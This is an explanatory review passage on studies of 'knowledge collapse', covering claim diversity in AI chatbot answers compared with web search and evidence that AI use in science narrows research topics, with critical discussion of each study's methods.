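Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how varied the claims in AI answers are. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall, and split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims. They then grouped claims with the same meaning and used entropy to calculate the effective number of different claims per topic.

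GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621 claims. Up to 40 web pages from a Google search for the topic's name reached 3,110, 19 percent more, and the method probably understates their variety. Letting models retrieve web pages raised their average by about 660 claims, from roughly 940. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. On topics tied to particular countries, the claims matched English Wikipedia better than the local-language edition for five of eight countries, and they did not match the local-language edition significantly better for any country.

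These results only partly support the idea of knowledge collapse. In three of the four model families, variety increased from one generation to the next instead of narrowing. The baseline also overstates the variety people get from web search, because few people read 40 pages on a topic. Someone who used to read the first two results may now see a wider range of claims in an AI answer. The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so an assistant that stopped repeating myths about the Berlin Wall would score lower.

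The most prominent evidence about science comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. They used a language model to find papers that apply AI methods among 41.3 million publications in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI papers covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics than other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that separate groups were working around one popular result.

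To measure range, the researchers converted each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space where similar papers lie close together. They drew equal-sized samples of AI papers and other papers and compared the distance from each sample's centre to its furthest point. This comparison does not show that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers were only 0.75 percent of the total, and adding a narrow set of papers to a broad one cannot make the combined set narrower. Science would narrow only if AI projects replaced work on other topics, which is possible, but the comparison does not test for it.

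The finding is also a correlation, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge. AI papers clustered in topics with plentiful data, so the methods may suit some topics better than others. Most of the papers used older techniques such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories and are not tools for finding or summarising literature. Results for the years since ChatGPT show the same pattern but are preliminary.

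Other studies disagree about whether AI narrows or broadens research. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI tends to be more novel in what it studies and in how it combines earlier ideas. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' result, since papers can each be novel and still cluster in the same few areas. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) examines systems closer to those people now use. It had AI agents generate research ideas from published papers in many fields, and found that the ideas were coherent and grounded in the literature but did not substantially widen the range of what scientists explore. If many scientists asked such an agent for their next project, each might get a sensible suggestion, but the same questions might still go unstudied.
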